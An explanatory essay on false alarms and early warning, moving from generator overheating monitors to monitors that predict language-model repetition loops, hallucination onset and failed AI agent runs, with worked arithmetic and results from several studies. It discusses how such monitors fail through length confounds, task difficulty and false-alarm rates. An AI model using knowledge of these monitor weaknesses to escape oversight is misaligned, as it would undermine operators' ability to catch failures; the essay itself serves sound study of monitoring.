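Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases, and a monitor catches 90 percent of failures but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of healthy cases. (These rates are illustrative, not measurements from generators.) In a million cases, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures and gives 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 healthy cases. So 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112.

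For any other rates, let b be the base rate, h the share of failures the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(failure | alarm) = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

With b = 0.0001, h = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this comes to 0.9 percent. Catching every failure instead of 90 percent of them would raise it only to 1.0 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would raise it to about 8 percent. When failures are rare, a designer who wants believable alarms should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms.

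If each case is one day of one generator, the failure happens about once in 27 years, and a false alarm comes roughly every 100 days. The crew would get about 110 false alarms for each real one. An operator could retire without ever seeing a real alarm, so it isn't surprising that the crew stops running to the monitor. But if they respond to only one alarm in ten, and can't tell which are real, they act on 9 failures per million cases instead of 90. This removes nine-tenths of the detector's benefit, even though its sensitivity hasn't changed.

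Ignoring the alarms may also cost more than responding to them. Maughan puts the repair cost of a single failure at more than $15 million. If a prompt response would save that amount, it is worth spending up to about $134,000 to respond to an alarm with even a 0.9 percent chance of being real. Checking the gas flow and the filter test costs far less. Shutting down a large generator and opening it may well cost more, so the owners needed a cheap way to sort the alarms first.

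### A second check, and errors that two checks share

Suppose a second check confirms 90 percent of the real failures and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the healthy cases, and that operators act only when both checks raise an alarm. Suppose also that the checks are independent, so that among healthy cases a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and among failures the same is true of misses. The second check then confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, which raises the chance that an alarm is real from 0.9 percent to 45 percent. However, the operators now miss 19 of every 100 failures instead of 10.

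The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that a share s of the first monitor's false alarms comes from something that always fools the second check as well, such as oil mist. The number of false alarms that survive both checks is

9,999 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.01)

| Checks | Share of false alarms with a common cause | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
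| One | – | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two | 1% | 81 | 199 | 29% |
| Two | 10% | 81 | 1,090 | 7% |
| Two | 50% | 81 | 5,049 | 1.6% |
| Two | 100% | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

An overlap of only 1 percent doubles the false alarms that get through. With complete overlap, the second check is worse than having no second check, since it rejects nine real alarms and no false ones.

The monitor's filter test is a good second check against some errors. If a clogged pipe or faulty electronics caused the low reading, removing particles from the gas won't restore it. The test is probably much weaker against oil mist. The patent *Generator monitoring apparatus* (1978) describes a filter that leaves the gas "signal-free", so it presumably removes oil droplets too. The reading would then recover after an oil-mist alarm just as it does after overheating, and the operator would mistake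 the false alarm for a real one.

The same patent proposes adding a second ion chamber with a heater. At about 150 °C, a typical oil mist turns to gas, while the pyrolysis particles mostly remain. If both chambers show a drop, the machine is overheating. If only the unheated one does, the likely cause is oil. But in the main design both chambers take gas from the same pipe, so a blockage could lower both readings and falsely indicate overheating. The filter test would expose that error, so the two methods work better together.

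In the Ontario Hydro generator, Braun and Brown found that heated chambers were less sensitive to pyrolysis particles whatever the insulation, although General Electric had stated that heating did not change this sensitivity. In some cases the reading never fell to the 50 percent alarm level. Braun and Brown recommended heating only where oil mist was a severe problem. The second check in the arithmetic above kept 90 percent of the real alarms, and a heated chamber may keep fewer.

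Air-cooled generators need a different comparison because they draw in particles from the room. Environment One's *GCM-X Installation And Operation Manual* describes a cloud chamber that samples both the generator's air and the air around it, with a separate alarm for the difference between the two. Welding fumes that reach both sampling lines should largely cancel out.

Operators can also test an alarm by changing the load. At one plant, a monitor gave an alarm at full load. The alarm cleared when the operators cut the load by about 20 percent and returned when they went back to full load. An inspection found a burning connection in the winding. There is no obvious reason for the effects of oil mist or a blocked pipe to follow the load so closely, so an alarm that does is stronger evidence of overheating than a second reading of the same gas. The test can't distinguish a dangerous hot spot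 from a harmless one, because under some operating conditions the metal parts at the ends of the core get hot enough to burn off paint or oil without harming the generator.

### The record since 1989

Over about 25 years, the manufacturers dealt with the causes of invalid alarms one at a time. They replaced the flow meter that kept clogging, moved the readings to the control room, and added a device that collects a gas sample for the laboratory during an alarm. By the end of the 1980s, the monitor could run the filter test automatically and report low gas flow, lost power and internal faults each separately. More than 500 of these newer monitors have gone into service.

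Monitors built after 1990 seem to be much better. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, surveyed users of these newer monitors. Of the utilities that answered, 29 had a total of 91 monitors. Nineteen reported no invalid alarms and two reported some. The published summary doesn't give the number of alarms or the years of operation, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. One respondent received no alarm during a major rotor failure because a sensing line was clogged. Twerdochlib (2005), in *Integral condition monitor for detecting overheating in an electric generator*, still named water in the sampling pipes as a cause of false alarms, though that patent application was for a design without the pipes.

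Maughan reports 20 valid alarms known to the manufacturers and estimates, very roughly, that they could have saved $150 million in repairs. Manufacturers are more likely to hear about successes than about failures their monitors missed. The list even includes a generator core that melted after several months of intermittent alarms and 30 minutes of continuous alarm.

There are 20 known valid alarms and more than 500 newer monitors, so most crews have probably never seen a valid alarm. Reducing false alarms doesn't solve that problem. Nine of the 29 utilities also rated their operator training as poor. At a British plant, workers forgot to reopen the valves to the hydrogen coolers after rewinding a generator. The monitor gave an alarm 30 minutes before the machine failed, but nobody acted on it in time. Maughan recommends that the control room screen show a checklist as soon as an alarm arrives,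 and that operators treat every alarm as valid unless they have information that rules it out.

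## Repetition loops in language models: warning before the first loop

A language model sometimes repeats the same phrase or paragraph until it uses up its token budget, the maximum length its operator allows for one response. Someone reading back through a loop can usually mark the token where the first cycle begins, whereas most AI failures have no clear starting point. Researchers can then check whether an alarm came before or after that token, so they can measure early warning more exactly for loops than for most fires or generator faults.

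### How a model gets stuck

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped when they chose each token with little or no randomness. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76 percent of its responses and the largest in 37 percent.

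In one case, a small model had to work out a probability about letters paired into words. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a pair in alphabetical order, and eventually began repeating a single statement. When the researchers gave a larger model the text from just before the final loop, the larger model made substantial progress without looping.

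Their explanation is that a useful next step is often harder to learn than a useless one. Suppose the training examples take the right step 70 percent of the time and restate a known fact the other 30 percent. If the model can't distinguish the right step from nine other plausible ones, it spreads the 70 percent across all ten, at 7 percent each. Restating the fact still has a 30 percent chance, so it is the most likely choice, and it will be again when the model returns to the same point.

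Repetition then reinforces itself. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that the models drew mostly on the very beginning of the text and on the latest tokens. Once the latest tokens repeat, the model becomes increasingly confident of repeating them. There may also be an incipient stage. Before the models repeated exact wording, they restated the same ideas in different words, and many of these sentences started with "But" or "Wait".

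Loops mainly affect smaller open models. Duan and colleagues assembled 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, such as long divisions to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. The worst open model looped on 62 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, commercial models from 2025 since replaced by newer ones, looped on 5 to 7 percent, and neither looped on two sets of difficult exam questions.

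### Classifying, detecting and warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a monitor can do: classify a finished response as looping or healthy, detect a loop that is already under way, or warn before the first cycle begins. Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC on whole responses, which measures only the first job.

Whole-response AUROC uses each response's highest score and ignores where in the text it occurred. To show how much this hides, De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of three probes. They erased every score except the highest in each response, which usually lay deep inside the loop. The AUROC did not change, but the share of loops with an alarm before the onset fell to 1 or 2 percent. They then shuffled the original scores at random within each response, which scattered the high ones over the whole text.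 The AUROC was again the same, but the share rose to about 95 percent.

They cite a similar problem in medicine. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions but only 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on predictions made before clinicians had begun to test or treat for sepsis. The model may have been responding partly to signs that clinicians already suspected it.

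### Setting the threshold from healthy responses

To measure warning separately, De Negri and colleagues devised a protocol called PREWARN and tested it on three small open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with some randomness and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every response that hit the limit, judged whether it had looped, and quoted the place where the loop began. People then checked these judgements in the test data. They confirmed at least 97 percent of the responses labelled as loops, but moved the starting point in 8 to 26 percent of those they confirmed, depending on which of the three models had written them.

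The protocol starts with an error budget. For loops, this is a false-alarm budget β, the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm. The researchers run the monitor over a separate set of healthy responses and choose the threshold τ:

τ = the lowest threshold at which (healthy responses with an alarm) ≤ β × (all healthy responses)

One high-scoring token is enough to raise an alarm, so only the highest score in each response matters for setting the threshold. For Apertus, this step used roughly 3,500 healthy responses. With a false-alarm budget of 5 percent, the threshold is the lowest one at which no more than about 175 of them raise an alarm. As with the recording of a telephone room's air, the result depends on how well the sample represents later responses.

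The researchers then keep the threshold fixed, run the monitor over new responses, and compare the first alarm in each looping response with the onset of the loop. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged loops whose first alarm came before the onset. The lead is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset. Both figures leave out loops that raised no alarm, so they mean little unless the monitor flags nearly all loops.

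### Results at a 5 percent budget

The main monitors were probes that read one layer of the model's activations at every token. They were trained to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset, so that they would learn to respond before any repetition was visible. The table compares them with two simple alternatives. The length rule raises an alarm only when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit. Random alarms flag tokens by chance, at a rate that uses up the same budget.

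| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Loops flagged | First alarm before onset (share of flagged loops) | Median first alarm, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Random alarms | 0.8901 | 32% | 25% | 985 after onset |
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 after |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| Llama | Random alarms | 0.8810 | 29% | 34% | 632 after |
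| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 100% | 0% | 2,958 after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.9986 | 100% | 59% | 137 before |
| Mistral | Random alarms | 0.9026 | 35% | 17% | 1,254 after |
| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 100% | 0% | 3,688 after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 99% | 26% | 108 after |

The length rule has a nearly perfect AUROC because every looping response hits the length limit and very few healthy ones do. But it never warns in advance, because the loop has already used up the budget when the response hits the limit. The probes have about the same AUROC, and on Apertus and Llama their first alarm usually comes before the loop.

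Random alarms look better in the table than they are. On Apertus, they flag only 32 percent of loops, and in 25 percent of those the alarm comes before the onset, so they give early warning of 8 percent of all loops. The probe gives early warning of 66 percent. On Mistral, the figures are 6 percent for random alarms and 26 percent for the probe.

Other simple rules measured repetition in the text or the model's confidence in its next token. Most flagged nearly all the loops, but even the best gave an early warning in only 30 percent of the loops it flagged on Apertus, 36 percent on Llama and 20 percent on Mistral. This is unsurprising because nothing repeats until the first cycle is complete. A more complex probe, which also trains small additions to the layers below it, raised the early-warning rate by only four to six percentage points. It also requires running part of the model a second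 time.

About 3 percent of Apertus's test responses looped. In 1,000 responses, the probe would flag all 32 loops, 21 of them before they began, and would raise about 54 false alarms. So more than three in five alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the only consequence of a false alarm is generating the response again.

A stricter budget removes much of the warning. At 1 percent, the early-warning rate falls to 43 percent on Apertus, 18 percent on Llama and 8 percent on Mistral, and the median alarm comes after the onset on all three. At 10 percent, the early-warning rate rises to 75, 72 and 38 percent.

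The probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. De Negri and colleagues left competitive programming and medical reasoning out of both training and calibration, and the early-warning rate on these prompts fell to 46, 20 and 12 percent. The false-alarm rate also fell, from around 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, so the thresholds were in effect much stricter than on familiar prompts. Recalibrating on healthy responses to the new prompts might recover some of the missed warnings. The more elaborate probes did better overall, but their performance was uneven. On Llama, one of them gave early warning of 95 percent of the programming loops and 2 percent of the medical ones.

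### Whether the probes are measuring length

Text length could explain part of these results. On Apertus and Llama, a loop typically begins after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that responded only to length would give some warnings without detecting any sign of a loop. Every probe flagged more tokens in healthy responses as those responses got longer.

The best evidence against a pure length effect comes from Apertus, where the more elaborate probes flagged a larger share of tokens long before a loop began than at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses. On Llama, these probes flagged just as large a share in healthy responses once the responses were long enough. On both models, the simple probes flagged the last 256 tokens before a loop about three times as often as earlier ones. But those tokens also come later in the response, so length could explain some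 of that rise too.

A more direct test would include a comparison with an alarm that goes off when a response passes a set length, chosen so that 5 percent of healthy responses trigger it. None of the simple rules in the study does this, since the length rule triggers only at the length limit. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 66 and 59 percent reflects a real sign of an approaching loop.

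Mistral's loops begin earliest, at a median of about token 410, compared with 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama. These onsets can be calculated from the length rule's delay because every loop runs to token 4,096. The Mistral probe has less text to work with before the failure, and it flags tokens just before the onset no more often than earlier ones. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

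### How the choice of onset changes the lead

De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first cycle, before any reader could know that the text will repeat. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) places it where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. Suppose a loop repeats every 100 tokens and an alarm comes 60 tokens after the loop starts. The alarm is 60 tokens late by the first convention and 40 tokens early by the second. Pipis and colleagues use their test of 20 appearances only to label responses, but if the onset were the moment a response met that test, the same alarm would come 1,870 tokens early.

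This helps explain why Duan and colleagues report much longer leads. Their monitor warned of 64 to 76 percent of loops, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, roughly ten times the leads on Apertus and Llama. But they measured the lead up to the point where the text itself began to repeat, and their monitor raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of healthy cases. Half of their test cases were loops, a far higher share than an operator would normally see. One of their models fell into such loops on about 6 percent of ordinary exam questions. If its monitor performed as well there as in the test, 1,000 responses would produce about 46 real warnings and 260 false alarms.

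A slightly late alarm matters little for a loop. On Mistral, the median alarm comes 108 tokens after the onset, when nearly 3,600 tokens of the budget remain, so stopping there still avoids about 97 percent of the waste. Advance warning matters more when the first few tokens cause the harm. At 50 tokens a second, the 172-token lead on Apertus lasts about three and a half seconds, so only a program could respond in time. De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested whether stopping or restarting a response at the alarm prevents the loop.

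### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A single high score does not trigger an alarm in the monitor built by Duan and colleagues. They use CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Each new reading x goes into a running total S, minus a fixed allowance k:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The alarm sounds when the total S passes a limit h. The allowance lies between the average reading in a healthy system and the average after a fault, so healthy readings tend to lower S and readings after a fault tend to raise it. S can't fall below zero, because a long healthy period could otherwise take it far below zero and delay the alarm.

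*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a process whose readings normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the average is about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations, the total develops like this:

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above normal | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
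| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when one reading is three standard deviations from normal, and none of these readings comes close. The running total passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth after the change. On average, CUSUM with these settings detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 readings, while the ordinary chart takes 44. It also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of one every 370. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of three standard deviations, taking 2.6 readings instead of 2.0.

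CUSUM therefore suits a weak signal that persists. It adds up a slow, steady rise, which a smoke detector's drift compensation would subtract. CUSUM works only if the normal average stays the same.

### The onset of a hallucination

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied CUSUM to hallucination, in which a model writes something false or unsupported. The test data were 2,700 responses, and annotators had marked at least one hallucinated passage in 943 of them. The onset is the first token of the first such passage. These passages average about 11 tokens, so a monitor has to detect them quickly.

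Itkin's monitors use 33 measurements for each token, none of them taken from activations. They include text statistics, a check of whether one text supports another, and the probabilities the model gave to its words. Itkin set all the monitors to raise one false alarm per 100 tokens of healthy text on average. A linear score for each token took 31 tokens on average to detect a hallucination, and a more flexible score took 18. A small neural network that carries information forward from token to token took 11.5 when combined with CUSUM, which adds up scores across tokens. Most of the improvement came from scoring individual tokens better, while adding up the scores saved about 4.5 tokens.

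Those delays cover only the hallucinations that the monitors caught. The network with CUSUM caught 24 percent of the hallucinations, and the flexible score caught 40 percent. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens, by which time a typical hallucinated passage has long ended.

The monitors missed this many even though they were allowed frequent false alarms, at a rate of one per 100 tokens. Responses in this collection average about 120 tokens, so that rate comes to more than one false alarm per healthy response. If false alarms were independent, about 70 percent of healthy responses would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower that share, but De Negri and colleagues allowed only 5 percent. Itkin estimates that holding false alarms to 1 percent of responses would require a per-token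 rate about a hundred times lower.

In theory a monitor could react much faster. If γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token supplies, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

delay = ln(γ) / D

Itkin estimates D at about 3.5, which gives a theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. The network's score captured only 0.78 of that 3.5, and adding a measurement or changing the training objective did not improve it. The theoretical minimum is probably too optimistic, because neighbouring tokens supply much of the same evidence.

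These results concern only detection. Itkin counts any alarm before the onset as a miss, and with false alarms this frequent, some of the misses may be alarms that came too soon. A monitor that raised an alarm ten tokens before every hallucination would get the same score as one that never did.

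## AI agents on long tasks: predicting a failed run

A failed agent run, unlike a loop, usually has no single point where the failure begins. The agent may make a mistake at step 4, correct it at step 6, and make another at step 9 that it never corrects. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, typically record only whether the final result was correct. Researchers therefore have to use thousands of these final results to work out which runs were already failing halfway through.

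A verdict given at the end of an agent's run comes too late to change it. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at the same customer-service task, fixing a phone that can't send picture messages. In both, the agent starts by diagnosing the fault and topping up the customer's data. In one, it then checks the phone's network settings and restores the service. In the other, it calls a tool that isn't available, repeats repairs that don't help, leaves the phone on 2G, and hands the customer over at step 20 with the problem unsolved. The paper's monitor, also called PrefixGuard, raised its first alarm at step 13, and acting on it would have saved seven steps.

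### What a monitor can read during a run

Each step adds to the log a message from the agent, usually a tool call, and whatever the tool returned, including any error. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using this log on 2,183 runs by web agents built on five models. One monitor used 31 simple measures from the log, such as how often the agent had repeated an action, looped or got an error. Another asked the agent several times at each step what it intended, what it would do and what it expected to change, then measured how much its answers disagreed.

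| Signal | What the operator needs | AUROC, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's stated confidence | The agent's answers | 0.54–0.69 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | Several extra queries per step | 0.62–0.79 |
| Measures from the log | The log | 0.68–0.85 |
| Token probabilities | Internal data, available for four of the five models | 0.63–0.86 |

The plain log predicted failed runs about as well as the token probabilities did, which helps customers who rent a model and may not be able to see those probabilities. The agent's stated confidence was the weakest signal.

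These scores compare individual steps. Pan and colleagues counted a step as failing if it came at or after the first critical error that the agent never corrected. A language model located that error in each failed run, and its answer was within one step of the human answer in 80 percent of the 150 runs checked. The label relies on hindsight, because nobody watching at the time could know whether the agent would recover.

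### How PrefixGuard turns a partial run into a risk score

PrefixGuard needs only the final verdicts for training. It processes each step as follows:

1. A fixed program sorts the log entry into fields such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model works out the sorting rules once, beforehand, so none has to run during monitoring.
2. The monitor counts the words and word pairs in the entry, giving more weight to those that are rare in the training data.
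3. A small neural network gives the step a probability of belonging to each of 16 event types (32 on one benchmark). The types have no preset meaning. Training forms them to be useful for predicting failure.
4. A second small network keeps a running summary of the events so far and converts it into a risk score between 0 and 1. The same event can raise the risk after one history and not after another.

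The designer also chooses a warning horizon H, the number of steps ahead within which the monitor should predict failure. For step t of a run that ends at step T, the training label is

label = 1 if the run fails and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

With H = 3, only the last four steps of a failed run are labeled 1. The phone example uses this horizon, so by these labels its alarm at step 13 of 20 came four steps too soon. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labeled 1, including the early ones where nothing has gone wrong yet.

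The alarm threshold, like the one for loops, is based only on successful runs. The false-alarm budget here is 10 percent. For tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated customer, Huang and colleagues set the threshold using 718 successful runs.

They also converted the monitor into small state diagrams, which have about 5 to 32 states on average and let an operator trace how a run reached a risky state. The diagrams kept about 91 percent of the original monitor's ranking score. When they added five rules for retail agents to one of these diagrams, they found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes.

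### Lead time against failures caught

Huang and colleagues count a failure as caught if the first alarm comes before the final step. They measure lead time from that alarm to the end of the run, as a share of the run's length, and average it over all failed runs, counting each miss as zero. The table shows the shortest and longest horizons. The baseline is a neural network that takes only the name of each tool and the status of the call as input. It had the best average ranking score of the four baselines.

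| Benchmark | Monitor and horizon | Failures caught | Average lead | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (websites) | PrefixGuard, 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| | Baseline, unlimited | 34.9% | 11.7% | 9.4% |
| tau2-Bench (customer service) | PrefixGuard, 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
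| | Baseline, unlimited | 75.2% | 16.2% | 10.3% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | PrefixGuard, 3 steps | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
| | Baseline, unlimited | 90.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | PrefixGuard, 3 steps | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |
| | Baseline, unlimited | 99.4% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

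A longer horizon always gave more lead time, but on three of the four benchmarks the unlimited horizon caught fewer failures than the three-step one. This is probably because a longer horizon labels more normal-looking steps as failing, which makes the scores less distinct. On tau2-Bench, an 8-step horizon caught 98.8 percent of failures with an average lead of 26 percent, or about four steps in a run of 15. A 12-step horizon increased the lead to about five steps but caught only 86.2 percent of failures.

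The share of failures a method catches means little without knowing how early it catches them. One baseline, which flags unusual combinations of tool calls, caught every failure on three benchmarks, but on average only one or two steps before the run ended. The failure was already under way by then, so the method gave hardly any early warning.

Huang and colleagues also asked a general language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to estimate the risk of failure based on the run so far. They graded it by how well it ranked steps close to a failure above all other steps. On SkillsBench it scored 0.08, no better than random guessing, while PrefixGuard scored 0.59.

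About a third of the tau2-Bench runs failed, so most alarms there were real. If only 2 percent of runs failed, the version with the 8-step horizon would give about 112 false alarms for every 20 real ones, a milder version of the problem generator operators face.

### False alarms from models used as judges

An operator can also show a language model the run after every step and ask whether to continue or raise an alarm. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentForesight* on teams of agents that solved maths problems, wrote code or looked up facts. They compared general models with AgentForesight-7B, a much smaller model they had trained for the job. They marked a model wrong on a successful run if it raised an alarm at any step.

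| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Failed runs with the error placed at the exact step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% |

Asking at every step makes errors add up, which helps explain why the general models' rates are so high. Runs in this collection average 11.5 turns. A judge that wrongly raised an alarm on 5 percent of turns, independently each time, would raise at least one false alarm in about 45 percent of successful runs.

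AgentForesight-7B learned from shortened versions of failed runs. The right answer was to continue when a version stopped just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm when it included that error. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. A second round of training rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent.

Its false-alarm rate of 2.37 percent comes from 4 of 169 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 6 percent. The test runs were also unusually clean, because Zhang and colleagues had discarded every successful run with an invalid tool call or a step that a language model judged to have strayed from its goal. Ordinary successful runs contain many such missteps, and three of the four false alarms came from similar ones, in which an agent checked an answer, at first found it wrong, and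 then corrected itself. The detector would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary runs, as would a smoke detector whose alert level was set in a freshly filtered room.

The researchers had inserted the error themselves in more than half of the failed runs in the full collection, including all the failed coding runs. In the fact-finding tasks, most errors arose naturally. AgentForesight-7B did far better on coding than on fact-finding, where its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was small.

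### How much the first tool result gives away

Some failures are predictable almost from the start. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool for answering questions and controlled what it returned. Some runs got correct pages and others got misleading ones throughout. Bad results hurt performance more than no results did. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 out of 100 when the tool returned correct pages, 22.3 when it returned no evidence, and 4.7 when it returned pages shuffled so that they didn't match the request.

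The researchers then trained a simple classifier on what anyone could observe after the first tool call. It used the length of the text, signs of uncertainty in what the agent wrote, and the overlap in wording between the question, the search and the returned page. Its AUROC for predicting failed runs was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the shuffled pages, which are the easiest to recognise, the scores were still 0.75 and 0.76.

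The classifier may have been detecting the sabotaged search tool as much as any trouble in the agent. In these runs the tool kept misleading the agent after the first call, so a bad first step was strong evidence that the run would fail. When the tool gave one misleading page and then worked normally, the same classifier's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.52, close to chance. A first-step warning is informative if the fault persists, just as an overheating wire is most dangerous if the current keeps flowing.

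Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step, because it could express doubt about a page and follow it anyway. Rejecting the bad pages didn't help much. In one test with the same model, a filter rejected nearly all of them, but the agent then had to answer from memory, which was often wrong.

### Telling a hard task from a run going wrong

None of these results show what the monitor's predictions are based on. Suppose an office agent does two jobs, 100 times each. It fails 10 times at renaming files and 80 times at booking a trip with several stops. A monitor could ignore everything the agent does and use only the job title, giving every renaming run a risk of 0.1 and every booking run a risk of 0.8.

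To calculate AUROC, pair each of the 90 failures with each of the 110 successes, which gives 9,900 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking | Renaming | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | Correct |
| Renaming | Booking | 10 × 20 = 200 | Wrong |
| Booking | Booking | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Renaming | Renaming | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900 = 0.85. That would look respectable in a paper, but the AUROC within either job is 0.5. This monitor, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, would stop all the bookings, including the 20 that would have succeeded, and miss all 10 failed renamings.

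Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, looked for this effect in large collections where the same agent had attempted the same task several times. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task, then

overall AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

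In the office example, w is about a quarter because there are only two jobs. In the real collections it was at most 0.07 percent, so overall AUROC barely measured whether a monitor could distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On one collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored 0.945 overall but 0.5 within tasks.

Monitors that did read the run added little at first. On the same collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, it stayed at about 0.50 for the first twenty turns, while the overall score was about 0.66. EarlyEval, a published monitor, scored up to 0.72 overall before the agent had done anything, but between 0.45 and 0.52 within tasks during the first five steps. Probes on the activations of two open models averaged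 about 0.51.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found an information leak in how some researchers test early warning. Testing a monitor "25 percent of the way through" a run requires knowing the run's total length, which is related to failure. One monitor scored 0.63 at that point, but 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had a similar amount of text to read.

Failures may also become harder to predict as agents improve. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Each model contributed few comparable pairs, so the individual figures are rough, but the trend was fairly clear.

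Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard, and Huang and colleagues report no within-task scores. Some evidence suggests that PrefixGuard's longest warnings partly reflect task difficulty. Every task in its test data also appears in its training data, and TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, so the monitor could learn from the wording which tasks usually fail. It could also learn to recognise the weaker of the 31 models. On SkillsBench with the unlimited horizon, PrefixGuard's alarms for the failures it caught came on average only a fifth of the way through the run. At long horizons, a simpler monitor that ignored the order of the steps did as well or better.

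Task difficulty is a poor explanation for the short-horizon result on tau2-Bench. In 29 to 41 percent of the model-task pairs, depending on the domain, some attempts succeeded and others failed. A monitor that used only the task and the model would have to flag all the attempts in such a pair or none, so it would be unlikely to catch 99.7 percent of failures with 12 percent false alarms. PrefixGuard probably detected signs of failure in the runs themselves, but mostly in their last few steps. Task difficulty can't explain AgentForesight's results on inserted errors either, because each of those failures began as a successful run of the same task.

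### When stopping a run pays

Knowing that a task is hard is still useful, mainly before the run starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks an agent solved. With 2 million tokens, the agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 162 when it favoured tasks with a good chance of success for the tokens they needed, judged partly from another model's record. With the best possible selection, based on full knowledge of the success rates, it solved 173.

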